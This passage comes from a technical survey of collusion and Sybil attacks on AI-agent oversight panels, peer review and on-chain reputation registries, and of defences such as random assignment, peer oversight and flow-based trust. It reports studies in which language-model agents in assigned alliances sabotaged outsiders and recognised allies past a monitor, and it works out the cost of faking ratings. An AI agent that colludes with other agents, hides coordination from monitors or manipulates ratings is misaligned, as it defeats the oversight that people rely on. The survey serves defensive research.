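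Li and colleagues did not model fake identities, so the calculation that follows extends their formula and is not one of their results. Suppose one operator holds 50 of 150 identities and submits a paper under one of them. The other 49 are its allies, and the remaining 100 identities are honest. With four reviewers chosen at random, the paper meets an ally with probability

1 − C(100, 4) / C(149, 4) = 0.80.

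The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of fakes. It also gives the chance that fakes fill at least two of the four places, which matters for the score trimming discussed below.

| Fakes alongside 100 honest identities | At least one fake reviewer | At least two |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 1% |
| 10 | 30% | 3% |
| 25 | 58% | 17% |
| 50 | 80% | 40% |
| 100 | 94% | 69% |

A larger pool does not help if the operator adds identities as the pool grows. The ring of 20 became harmless in a large pool because it stayed at 20. If the operator always holds a third of the identities, the chance of meeting an ally stays at about 1 − (2/3)^4, or 80%, whether the pool has 150 identities or 150,000. Random assignment therefore helps only if something else, such as an admission check, limits the share of fakes.

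### Rings without a common operator

Even an accurate limit on fake identities would still leave groups of separate participants who collude. In August 2026, AAAI, which runs one of the largest AI conferences, told its community that it had received evidence of people coordinating their bids outside the conference system (AAAI, 2026). *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) describes public posts in which reviewers invite strangers to bid on each other's papers and exchange high scores.

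Such pacts should fail if the partners deal with each other only once. A reviewer gains nothing by inflating the score of a partner's paper, because the partner decides separately whether to return the favour, and doing so takes effort and risks a penalty. Both partners can foresee this, so neither has a reason to start. Xing and Brian argue that the pacts last because authors always see their own reviews, new deadlines come every few months, and the recruitment group remembers who kept their word. Agents that meet repeatedly under stable names could enforce a pact in the same way.

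Reviewers who share a hidden aim would have to find each other before they could collude. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, October 2026) found that some language-model agents with such an aim could identify each other in a public channel, even though nobody had told them who their partner was and a monitor was reading the messages. The researchers had assigned the aim, and all the agents in each trial ran on models from the same family, so the result shows only that an alliance can form without a common operator to introduce its members.

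### How rings treat outsiders

A ring can also sabotage papers by non-members. In some of the Sydney simulations, reviewers could score a competitor's paper two levels below their honest score. This may push the paper below the cutoff and free a place, but the saboteur can't choose which paper takes it. If every agent has the same number of papers in contention, a ring of k members is k times as likely to benefit as a single reviewer, while the risk of an audit stays the same.

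The language-model agents went further than this incentive explains. Each conference had 50 agents, including two rings of five, and ran for ten rounds. With a fixed limit on submissions, ring members running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 75% of their chances to sabotage an outsider, compared with 12% for reviewers outside the rings. For Qwen3.7-Flash, the figures were 30% and 13%.

Li and colleagues then told ring members to count only their own accepted papers, so they were still members but no longer shared a goal. DeepSeek members still sabotaged outsiders in 39% of cases and other reviewers in 12%, and for Qwen the figures were 26% and 15%. Numerical agents with the same selfish goal showed no such gap.

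This is good evidence that telling these models they belong to an alliance makes them more hostile to outsiders. It is weaker evidence about what agents would do unprompted, because the instructions listed sabotage as a permitted option and both models were small and inexpensive. The sabotage also did not clearly lower the total value of the accepted papers. On an oversight panel, a ring could block good work from outsiders as well as pass bad work from its members.

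### How well random assignment works

Random assignment is the usual defence with the strongest evidence. Xing and Brian simulated a conference with 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers, in which a colluding ring that combined several tactics secured its intended assignment 67.3% of the time. Random assignment with a cap on the probability of each reviewer-paper pairing lowered this to 31.1% and kept 96.8% of the match between papers and reviewers' expertise.

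The cap also made it harder for ring members to trust one another. Bids are private, so a member whose partner never turns up as a reviewer can't tell bad luck from betrayal. Suppose members drop a partner after a set number of consecutive rounds without an assignment. Before the cap, a limit of three to five rounds deterred cheating and seldom expelled loyal partners. With the cap, the limit had to be at least seven rounds to protect loyal partners, but no more than five to deter cheating. These numbers depend on payoffs that Xing and Brian had to assume. An operator with fifty fakes has no partners to distrust, so the loss of trust does nothing to stop a Sybil attack.

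The method is practical at full scale. In *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) report using it to match 22,495 papers with 24,854 reviewers while keeping 97.2% of the best achievable match quality. An added penalty eliminated cases in which two people bid on and reviewed each other's papers. The previous method would have produced 950 such cases. But among reviewers who had made at least one positive bid, more than half received only papers they had bid on. Bids therefore still strongly influenced assignments, and the floor may remain high for a large ring.

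For the main assignment rounds of its 2027 conference, AAAI has banned pairs of reviewers from reviewing each other's papers when both bid to do so. In Xing and Brian's simulation, a ban on mutual reviewing lowered the success rate of the simplest colluding pairs only from 31% to 26%, because often only one partner was assigned the other's paper. The ban had almost no effect on larger rings.

A scheme that uses AI reviewers may not need bids. Conferences need bids because human experts know different subjects, whereas a general-purpose model can review work in many fields. Purely random assignment would therefore reduce review quality less than it would at a conference, provided that the scheme also limits the share of fake reviewers.

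### What audits and trimming add

Audits have worked less well in these studies. In the Sydney model, auditors catch 1% of dishonest reviews and bar the offender from submitting for two rounds, so a reviewer loses an average of 0.02 rounds of submissions per false score. Even when informed of this penalty, ring members running on language models gave allies the top score in about 94–98% of cases. The model also favours audits by assuming that auditors can recognise a dishonest score.

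Looking for suspicious pairs did not solve the problem either. In areas of 100 agents with no limit on alliances, the value of accepted papers fell by 40% without detection and by 35% with it, although the detector flagged about 324 pairs per run.

Checks on a conference's overall results may miss a collusion ring. In Xing and Brian's simulation, the combined strategy displaced 70 honest papers when 5% of reviewers colluded, but it changed the average quality of accepted papers by only 0.002 standard deviations. The average changed so little because the displaced papers and their replacements were all close to the cutoff, so the harm fell on the particular authors whose papers were displaced.

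Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, tested established detection methods on two realistic datasets and concluded that bids and authorship alone cannot reveal collusion rings effectively. In a simulated conference with 18 colluders, Zhou and colleagues found a trade-off between catching colluders and avoiding false accusations. One detector found 16 of the colluders but flagged 89 reviewers, while a stricter one flagged about four reviewers, three of whom were colluders.

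Auditors can instead remove a suspected group's reviews and see how the decisions change, as Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026) propose in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*. They note that a larger ring can change more decisions but is harder to hide. However, auditors must already suspect a group to run this test, and a large effect does not prove that the group's reviews were dishonest.

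Penalties also deter software less than they deter people. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) point out that a developer can copy or slightly modify a banned agent and redeploy it at almost no cost. A ban on an agent therefore works only if it also applies to the operator.

Trimming deletes each paper's highest and lowest review scores before averaging the rest, which applies the filters used in number-agreement experiments to peer review. In the Sydney simulations, this removed 31% of a ring's advantage in pools of 50. It takes little effort and does not require identifying the ring.

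Most of the advantage survived because trimming removes the lowest score along with the highest. Suppose three honest reviewers give a paper 3, 5 and 6, and an ally gives it 10. The plain average is 6. Trimming removes the 3 and the 10, which leaves an average of 5.5, still well above the honest average of about 4.7. With two allies, trimming can raise the average. Scores of 5, 6, 10 and 10 average 7.75 before trimming and 8 after. When an operator holds 50 of 150 identities, two or more of them review its paper 40% of the time.

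### Giving several agents the power to prevent harm

All these defences base the decision on scores, and enough allies can dominate any set of scores. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, instead examine who controls each step of a decision. They call an agent responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point before that outcome, it could have guaranteed that no harm would occur, whatever the other agents did. A procedure has peer k-oversight if every harmful outcome has at least k responsible agents.

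Their main example has six factories that take turns dumping one load of waste each into one of three lakes. Three AI agents make the choices:

| Turn | Factory | Possible lakes | Agent in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F1 | A or B | Red |
| 2 | F2 | B or C | Amber |
| 3 | F3 | A or C | Green |
| 4 | F4 | A or B | Red |
| 5 | F5 | B or C | Amber |
| 6 | F6 | A or C | Green |

Each lake is within reach of four factories, and its fish die only if it receives all four loads. After three turns, either each lake has one load, or one lake has two, another has one and the last has none. In the first case, no lake can receive all four loads, because only two of the remaining factories can reach it. In the second, only the lake with two loads is in danger. The two remaining factories that can reach it belong to different agents, and either agent can save the fish by choosing another lake. The procedure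 therefore has peer two-oversight, and one rogue agent cannot cause harm if the others use their power to stop it.

Now suppose that Red and Amber secretly share an operator. That operator controls F1, F2, F4 and F5, the only factories that can use Lake B. It can kill the fish there, and Green cannot stop it. By the formal definition, one party is still responsible, but that party is the attacker. If any other two of the three agents share an operator, a different lake is at risk in the same way.

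If an operator controls j of the agents in a procedure with k-oversight, at least k − j other agents could have prevented any harm. In the factory example, k and j are both two, so this minimum is zero. Mohsen and Naumov therefore recommend (k + 1)-oversight against k colluding agents. The count is the same whether one operator controls the agents or separate agents collude.

Unlike in a vote, an operator gains nothing in this design by registering more identities, because a new identity has no power until someone puts it in control of a step. Adding agents does not automatically make the procedure safer either. Mohsen and Naumov proved that if any division of the steps among agents achieves k-oversight, k agents are enough, and they give an efficient algorithm for finding such a division. In the factory example, two agents suffice if one controls the first three factories and the other controls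 the last three. A designer can therefore use a few agents and check carefully that they are independent.

The guarantee requires a complete map of the possible decisions and harmful outcomes, which is realistic for a payment process but not for open-ended research. Agents must also act in sequence and see what the others have done. If three agents vote at the same time and all choose a harmful option, none of them could have prevented it alone, so nobody is responsible in this sense. Even when these conditions hold, an agent with the power to prevent harm must recognise the danger in time, and honest agents with the same blind spot may all miss it.

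## Two open registries of AI agents: Moltbook and ERC-8004

Moltbook and ERC-8004, which both opened in late January 2026, let anyone register AI agents in large numbers. Moltbook is a social network where agents post, comment and vote. ERC-8004 is a standard for listing and rating agents on blockchains. Their records show how many identities appear when an extra one costs almost nothing, although neither system oversees AI.

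### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook lets people watch but reserves posting and voting for AI agents. Within days of its launch on January 28, it reported 1.5 million registered agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, found only about 17,000 human owners in the site's database, or one for every 88 agents. Anyone with a simple script could register millions of agents because the site did not limit the rate of sign-ups. The site also had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI, so people could post as agents.

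Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of threat exposure, said on X that one of his agents had registered 500,000 accounts. If the site's total included them, a third of its agents came from one test, and the average of 88 agents per owner doesn't reflect the typical owner. The 17,000 owner accounts aren't a reliable count of operators either, because one person could hold several.

Wiz also found a configuration error that let anyone on the internet read and change the site's database, which held login tokens for the 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and private messages. An outsider could use a token to post as an existing agent, or use write access to edit any agent's posts. Neither attack needs a new account, so even a strict limit on registration would not have stopped them. Wiz contacted the site on January 31, and the site finished the repair about three hours later. The repair did not make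 it harder to register agents, and Fortune (2026) reported that the site's agent count had passed 1.6 million by the following Thursday.

In February, Moltbook introduced a test meant to keep humans out, but such a test does not stop one operator from running many accounts. *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Meta agreed in March to buy the site and that both founders were to join Meta's Superintelligence Labs. Moltbook is still running.

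Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) describes agents voting posts up or down, much as people do on Reddit. The votes fed a reputation score called karma, but they were not an oversight scheme, because no agent needed them to carry out an action. One record that Wiz published shows an agent with 502,223 karma and only 18 followers. This would fit a large number of votes cast with little effort, although it does not prove that this happened.

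The site does show why it is unsafe to draw a panel from a list of registered agents. Suppose a scheme picks nine reviewers at random from a large registry in which one operator holds a third of the accounts. The operator gets three seats on average and a majority 14% of the time. It gets at least one seat, enough to block a unanimous decision, 97% of the time.

### What ERC-8004 records

Ethereum is a blockchain that can run programs, known as smart contracts, and an ERC is a standard that such programs can share. ERC-8004 is for agents from different organisations that must decide whether to deal with one another. Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, notes that its authors came from the wallet company MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It defines three registries:

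- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a digital token. The token points to a file that describes the agent and lists the addresses of its services. An owner can sell the token, and the agent's ratings go with it.
- The reputation registry stores ratings. Each rating has a number, up to two labels and an optional link to supporting evidence, such as a record of payment.
- The validation registry is for checks on particular pieces of work. The agent's owner names a validator, which gives the work a score from 0 to 100, for example after running the same task again.

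Any blockchain account can rate an agent, except the owner's and any that the owner has authorised to manage the agent. The program that enforces this rule compares only account addresses, so an owner can open a second account and rate the agent from there.

Earlier drafts of *ERC-8004* were stricter. The first (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required all participants to register and the rated agent to authorise each reviewer in advance. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site let clients skip registration but kept the authorisation and limited scores to between 0 and 100. According to that draft, Sybil attacks could still inflate the reputation of fake agents. Authorisation doesn't prevent this, because an operator would authorise its own fake reviewers. It made it harder for strangers to lower a competitor's score, but it also let an agent turn away likely critics. The live version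 has neither the authorisation nor the 0–100 limit.

### Who is behind the registrations

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) from launch until May 13, 2026, when the three chains had more than 170,000 registered agents. They also retrieved the transaction fees, many of the payments to agents, and the files that agents and reviewers had linked to.

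| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal of flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
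| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents have no link to a file. Someone may reserve an identity before building the agent, so a placeholder is not necessarily abuse. A declared service is just an address in a file, so some of the 3%, 4% and 15% of agents that declare one may not work either.

The ownership records are not enough to determine how many operators there are. On Ethereum, the top 1% of accounts own 58.5% of the agents, and 446 batch transactions created almost half of the agents. On BNB Smart Chain, the top 1% own only 12.1%, but about half of the agents have the same description, that of an AI-driven trading agent. One operator may have spread its agents over thousands of accounts, or thousands of customers may have used the same template.

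An account that appears to be one large owner can also be distributing agents to many people. An account associated with Nookplot, a platform on Base, received 6,975 agents when they were registered and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. Anyone who counted owners before those transfers would have mistaken this distributor for a single very large operator.

### What a fake rating costs

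A reviewer pays only the network's transaction fee, which on Base is typically a fraction of a cent. Opening a new account is free, apart from the cost of sending it a little currency for fees. An attacker may not need new accounts, because one account can rate the same agent repeatedly. On Base, one reviewer rated a single agent 1,181 times.

The reputation registry has a summary function that averages the ratings. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single extra rating can move the average to any target t if its value is

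(n + 1)t − nm.

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero, and the registry accepts values from −10^38 to 10^38.

Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 would remove this particular attack, but it protects only agents that already have many honest ratings. Raising an average from m to 90 with ratings of 100 takes

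n(90 − m)/10

of them. An agent with one rating of 80 needs one more, whereas an agent with a hundred ratings that average 80 needs another hundred. Even those would cost only $0.27 on Base. Rated agents there have 4.3 ratings on average, and those on Ethereum have 2.0. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent could reach 90 with a single top rating.

These calculations apply to a user who averages every rating, which the standard warns against. Its summary function requires the user to list the reviewers to include, so a user can count only trusted reviewers. But that list is hard to draw up. The standard's designers expected other services to rate the reviewers, and Xiong and colleagues found that this layer does not yet exist. One project, Helixa, computes its own score instead of using the raw average, but this helps only its own users.

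Even honest ratings are hard to average because reviewers choose their own labels and scales. Some of the numbers are revenues in dollars. Under the label "review", some people rate out of 5 and others out of 100, so an agent rated 5 out of 5 and 80 out of 100 averages 42.5. Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, scores on the two chains were not significantly correlated.

Xiong and colleagues also compared the cost of manipulation with the money at stake. On Base, among agents whose payments they could identify, the median agent had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating. Manipulation is therefore cheap but not necessarily profitable, because an agent's past income doesn't show how much an attacker would gain by changing its score. The study also did not measure whether false ratings had cost anyone money.

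### How the researchers flagged reviewers

A new blockchain account usually needs currency for fees before it can do anything, and the first transfer to it leaves a public record. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer back through these first transfers. If account A first funded B, and B first funded C, then B and C both belong to A's group. They also joined groups across chains when the same address had funded reviewers on more than one chain. They then flagged reviewers who were in the same group.

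The share of reviewers who were flagged can be a poor guide to their effect on agents' feedback. On Ethereum, flagged reviewers made up almost three-quarters of reviewers but wrote only 41% of the ratings, so most rated agents kept some feedback after the researchers removed those ratings. On BNB Smart Chain and Base, flagged reviewers wrote 96% and 93% of the ratings, and most rated agents had no feedback left after the removal. Another table in the paper puts the share of rated agents left with no feedback at 15.5% on Ethereum, 72.3% on BNB Smart Chain and 89.4% on Base.

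The reviewers' behaviour suggests that many of the groups have a single operator. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the chain's total, and 73% of their ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 made no transactions after that.

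The method can also flag innocent people. To reduce this risk, the researchers did not count a shared smart contract as a common funder, because a contract may serve many unrelated users. But an exchange may pay its customers from an ordinary account, and two strangers who withdrew money from it would seem to have the same funder. Xiong and colleagues report no false-positive rate, so it is unclear how often the method flagged innocent people.

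The same precaution makes the method miss some real groups. One operator seems to control the 80 accounts on Base, but the basic rule would miss them because their money came through a contract. An operator could also avoid detection by funding each account from a different source. The percentages are therefore estimates of how many reviewers share a funder, and the true number of Sybils could be higher or lower.

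Payment records seem to offer a better test, since a paying customer has at least used the service, but at least 95% of ratings on every chain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made a payment of the kind the study tracked. Some of the others may still be honest, since they could have used a free service, paid in another way or tested automatically whether an agent responds.

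A payment also doesn't show that the reviewer is independent. On Base, 669 ratings included a code that leads to a real payment, in all but one case through the same escrow account. But the researchers flagged 713 of the 770 ratings with any proof of payment, so most of the 669 must have come from flagged reviewers. Either the method flagged real customers, or operators were paying their own agents and getting the money back, minus fees.

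Some of the flagged activity may not be an attempt to cheat. On Ethereum it looks like promotion. Among agents with a valid file, a declared service and other ratings for comparison, flagged ratings raised the score by a median of 15.9 points. On BNB Smart Chain, they lowered scores by about 9 points, and thousands of identical ratings of 70 don't look like promotion. An automated testing service using several accounts could produce the same pattern. The motive hardly matters when counting reviewers, because twenty accounts run by one operator are a single source.

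### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes to the standard:

1. Define one test that separates live agents from reserved identities, and hide the reserved ones from searches.
2. Give each label a fixed unit and range, and create one standard label for an overall rating.
3. Replace the plain average with a median or trimmed average, and limit how much one reviewer can contribute.
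4. Require each rating to refer to a payment or task that others can verify, or at least record which ratings do.
5. Make influence more expensive as the stakes rise, for example by taking a deposit that the reviewer loses after a successful dispute.
6. Group reviewers by shared funder or by verified identity, limit the influence of each group, and extend the ban on self-rating to everyone in the owner's funding group.

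The researchers have not built or tested these changes, and several would be weak on their own. If an agent has four honest ratings, which is close to the average number on Base, an operator could still set the median by adding five fake ones for slightly more than a cent. Requiring payment is a stronger defense if the program checks that the money reached the rated agent, but operators could still pay themselves.

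The sixth change comes closest to addressing the real problem because it tries to limit operators instead of accounts. But it would be less reliable than the study's figures suggest, because Xiong and colleagues examined a period when reviewers had little reason to hide who had funded them. If sharing a funder reduced their accounts' influence, operators would have a reason to use separate funders. Honest reviewers who funded their accounts through the same exchange, meanwhile, might have to share a single limit. Verified identities would avoid both problems, but the scheme would then depend on whoever issues them.

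Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the Ethereum team behind the standard and revised their paper after receiving feedback, but the revised paper does not include the reply. The draft of the standard that conceded the Sybil problem describes the protocol's contribution as making ratings public in a common format, and leaves others to work out which reviewers to trust. Singh defends the standard on similar grounds and advises users never to rely on unfiltered averages. This is a reasonable defence of a data format, but anyone who chooses agents by their ratings must first solve the Sybil problem themselves.

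The validation registry could reduce the need for ratings, since a validator checks the agent's work directly. It was still missing from the official live networks in September 2026. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed it in April as running only on test networks, and Singh reported in September that the developers had withdrawn it for rework. Meanwhile, some teams buy validation from particular companies. If the registry launches as the drafts describe, the agent's owner will choose the validator and could choose one it also controls, so users would have to check who runs the validator before trusting its score.

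## Reputation systems that limit what fake identities can gain

A plain average of ratings, like the one in ERC-8004, gives a fake reviewer as much weight as a real customer. A reputation system can do better by also taking into account who trusts the reviewer and who trusts those participants.

Such systems represent trust as a graph. Each identity is a node, and a link from one identity to another has a number showing how much the first trusts the second. A reputation function uses the whole graph to give every node a score. The best-known example is Google's PageRank, which gives a web page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it.

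### Why scores that ignore names can be copied

A reputation function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, so that renaming the nodes changes nobody's score and no participant gets special treatment. A function is sybilproof if an operator cannot use extra identities to catch up with someone who previously scored higher. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric function is sybilproof unless it gives everyone the same score.

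A graph with three nodes is enough to show why. B and C both trust A, A trusts B, and nobody trusts C.

1. Suppose the function scores A above C.
2. C's operator creates three fakes, A*, B* and C*, and copies the links: B* and C* trust A*, and A* trusts B*.
3. The graph now has two identical halves. If every node swaps names with its copy, all the links stay the same.
4. A symmetric function must therefore give A* the same score as A.

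The operator, who used to rank below A, now owns an identity that ties with it, although no honest participant trusts any of the fakes. The same steps work for a network of any size. The operator can often do better than a tie. If the function simply counts endorsements, C can also endorse A*, which then has three endorsements to A's two.

Copying a network of 100,000 agents takes 100,000 fake identities, but an attack may need far fewer. Loiseau's *Network Economics* (2016) gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric function is sybilproof even if each operator can add only one identity.

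### Choosing where trust starts

The copying argument fails if scores measure how much trust reaches each node from a chosen starting point. If that point is B, the operator can still create B*, but no path of links leads from B to any of the copies, so no trust reaches them. The function is no longer symmetric because it treats B differently from an identical node with another name.

Whoever chooses the starting point has considerable power. If one organisation chooses it for everyone, it acts as the kind of central authority that Douceur considered necessary. It does not have to certify each identity, but an identity that its trust never reaches has no influence. If every agent starts from itself, nobody has this power over the others, but two agents can disagree about a third's reputation. A panel that must produce a single decision still has to adopt somebody's point of view.

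A trusted starting point also guarantees little protection. PageRank can model a reader who follows links at random and, with probability ε at each step, jumps back to a trusted page. Tran, Min and colleagues note in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (2009) that fakes can still multiply a page's score by up to 1/ε, or almost seven when ε is 15%.

### What maximum flow guarantees

A stricter method treats each link as a pipe with a limited capacity. The maximum flow to a node is the largest amount that the pipes can carry to it from the starting point. Consider a network with three honest agents, D, E and F, and an operator with any number of identities:

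| Link | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Start to D | 5 |
| Start to E | 4 |
| D to F | 2 |
| E to F | 1 |
| D to the operator's region | 3 |
| E to the operator's region | 3 |
| Between the operator's own identities | 1,000 |

F can receive three units, two through D and one through E. The operator's region can receive at most six, because everything that enters it must cross one of two links, each with a capacity of three. The limit is the same whether the region contains ten fakes or 10,000, and however much they claim to trust one another. The operator can raise it only by persuading honest agents to extend more trust.

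However, the limit of six applies to the region as a whole only if all its identities share one flow. If the system calculates a separate score for each identity, every well-connected fake can score six, because each calculation can use the full capacity again. A hundred such fakes can then have a combined score of 600, while F still has three.

Maximum flow with separate scores nevertheless meets a weaker standard that Loiseau calls value-sybilproof, under which none of the operator's identities can score higher than its original one did. Loiseau adds that the method does not stop an operator from overtaking others, whereas Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, say that it does. A small example supports Loiseau. Suppose the starting point trusts V with three units and W with one, and V trusts W with three. W scores four and V scores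 three. V's operator then creates a fake identity and replaces V's link to W with one from the fake to W. Since no trust reaches the fake, W's score drops to one, and V overtakes W even though V's own score is still three.

### When every fake earns its own reward

Separate scores cause more trouble when agents do jobs for one another and favour those with a good record. Suppose agent X trusts agent Y because Y once did a job for it. A stranger, Z, then does a job for Y. Y reports this to X, which gives Z some credit and later does a job for Z in return. But Y could instead create a fake identity and report that it did a job for Y. X cannot tell the fake from Z, so it works for the fake, and Y can repeat this with a new one.

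Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, used this argument to claim that fakes can obtain unlimited work for nothing under any scoring rule with four reasonable properties:

- One report from a trusted agent can earn credit for a stranger.
- The names of the agents being scored do not matter.
- Agents with no links have no effect on anyone else's score.
- Agents gain nothing by misreporting their own work.

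Choosing a trusted starting point does not avoid the problem, because X already scores everyone from its own point of view.

Stannat and colleagues found a gap in the proof. Y had done real work for X, so one free job in return might be no more than a fair exchange. Seuken and Parkes agreed. The impossibility result still holds under the added condition that creating more fakes does not reduce the credit of earlier ones, because Y can then turn one real job into any number of free ones. Maximum flow with separate scores meets this condition.

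*Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust* (Seuken and Parkes, 2014) describes the choice designers face. If an agent fully trusts everyone a trusted agent recommends, fake identities can make unlimited gains. Passing on less trust can prevent unlimited gains, but fake identities can always make some smaller gain.

One method in a 2011 paper passes on less trust by recalculating an agent's score with each possible group of up to K other agents removed in turn, then keeping the lowest result. This limits the gains from an attack that uses K or fewer fakes. But honest newcomers need recommendations from more than K agents before they get any credit, and somebody still has to guarantee that no operator has more than K fakes.

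Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) conjecture in *MeritRank* that a reputation system can have only two of three properties: it can assess any kind of contribution, it needs no trusted party, and it resists Sybil attacks. Some systems depend on a trusted party to check identities. Others rely on cryptographic proofs that work was done, which can verify that a machine stored a file but not that someone gave good advice. Systems that rely on participants' ratings of each other are vulnerable to Sybil attacks. The conjecture fits the systems they survey, but they do not prove it.

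MeritRank allows fake identities some gain but tries to limit it. It scores participants by how often random walks from a trusted starting point reach them. Each agent's outgoing trust adds up to 100%, so an operator who endorses a hundred fakes divides its influence among them. Each walk also has a fixed probability of stopping at every step. If that probability is 40%, a walk that enters the operator's group of identities makes at most 2.5 visits there on average, however many fakes there are. MeritRank also lowers a participant's score if almost all the walks that reach it pass through the same intermediary.

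Nasrulin and colleagues simulated attacks on about three years of forum activity by 2,057 users at MakerDAO, an online organisation. Stopping the walks and penalising reliance on one intermediary each reduced the attacker's gains. Making old feedback count for less, a popular idea, increased them because an attacker can always supply fresh feedback from new fakes. The penalty for relying on one intermediary also affects honest newcomers whom only one established member knows.

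### SumUp: one vote per link

For voting, the system has to limit the operator's total number of votes, so all identities must share one flow. Tran and colleagues' system, SumUp, does this for websites where users vote on articles or videos. A vote counts only if a path with spare capacity connects the voter to a trusted vote collector, and it uses one unit of capacity on every link in that path.

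Setting the capacities is difficult. If every link can carry one vote, a collector with four contacts can collect only four votes. If every link can carry a hundred, so can each link to a fake. SumUp therefore makes links wide near the collector and narrow elsewhere:

1. The collector starts with 100 tickets and divides them among its contacts.
2. Each user who receives tickets keeps one and divides the rest among contacts who are one step further from the collector.
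3. A link's capacity is one plus the number of tickets that passed along it, except that the collector's own links do not get the extra unit. Once the tickets run out, every link further away can carry one vote.
4. The system collects as many votes as these capacities allow. If it collects more than half as many votes as there were tickets, it doubles the number of tickets and starts again.

An operator far from the collector can therefore cast about one vote for each link from an honest user to its region. Tran and colleagues tested this on the social networks of YouTube and Flickr and on an artificial network, with 100 such links in each. The attacker cast about 100 votes. SumUp collected more than 90% of honest votes when fewer than 1% of users voted. An earlier system, SybilLimit, would have let through about 30 fake votes per link.

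SumUp suits large votes better than small panels. If 1% of the YouTube network's 446,000 users vote, 100 fake votes make little difference alongside 4,460 honest ones, but they would easily outvote a panel of nine.

The one-vote limit also fails if the operator gets close to the collector, where links have more capacity. In one simulation, one of the collector's four links led directly to the attacker, who cast 800 votes and outvoted 400 honest users. The collector then reported the votes as false, and SumUp reduced the capacity of the links that had carried them. The attacker got only 97 votes on the next item and had lost all its links after about 22 rounds. This penalty works well for a website that ranks thousands of articles, but it does not reverse the first decision.

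The researchers also applied SumUp to real votes on the news site Digg, with its founder, Kevin Rose, as the collector. They flagged 800 popular articles for which SumUp accepted less than half of the votes. In a sample of 30, half showed signs of manipulation, such as an unusual number of voters who had registered that day. The rest showed no obvious sign of an attack. Honest voters with few links to others can also lower the share of accepted votes, so a low share is a reason to investigate but not proof of manipulation.

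### AgentValve: a limit on payments at risk

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) adapts maximum flow to markets where AI agents buy services from one another. It measures trust in money. To pay a seller $5, an agent must find one or more paths of trust to that seller with a combined spare capacity of $5. A program on a blockchain checks the paths, transfers the money and reserves $5 of capacity along them, so no other payment can rely on the same trust at the same time.

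The buyer's feedback determines what happens to the reserved capacity. After positive feedback, the capacity becomes available again and the buyer's direct trust in the seller increases by $5. Neutral feedback only makes the capacity available again. Negative feedback destroys the capacity. If the buyer gives no feedback before a deadline, the program treats this as neutral feedback.

This limits how much money honest agents can have at risk at any moment. If D and E each extend $3 of trust to an operator's region, honest buyers can have at most $6 at risk across all of the operator's identities.

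An operator could also pose as a buyer and leave false negative feedback to destroy trust between honest agents. AgentValve limits this by requiring an operator to pay honest sellers to gain access to honest agents' trust. If paths can have at most six links, the operator can destroy at most $5 of trust between honest agents for each dollar it pays honest sellers.

Zhang and colleagues proved both limits and tested a prototype. They built a network of 1,055 agents from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, treated five regions of it as attackers, and gave each region as many as 10,000 fake identities. The amount at risk did not change. Under two simpler rules, which summed positive ratings or the value of rated payments, it grew in proportion to the number of fakes. The test is good evidence that the software enforces the limit, but it provides little evidence of how high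 the limit would be in practice, because the researchers fixed the trust that honest agents extended to each region.

The protection also blocks legitimate payments when agents have few links. Of 100 test payments on the Ethereum network, 44 were impossible because the network had too little trust between buyer and seller, and AgentValve approved at most 50. On a denser artificial network of 8,192 agents, it approved nearly all payments. Fees were roughly $0.04 to $0.21 for a payment over one direct link.

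Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their limit applies to losses at a single moment, not to total losses over time. If an operator sells worthless work that buyers cannot recognise as worthless before the deadline, each payment ends with neutral feedback and the capacity becomes available again. The operator can then take another $6, for a total of $60 over ten rounds. This matters for services such as code review, because a buyer may not discover for months that a reviewer missed a serious flaw.

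### What earns a link between AI agents

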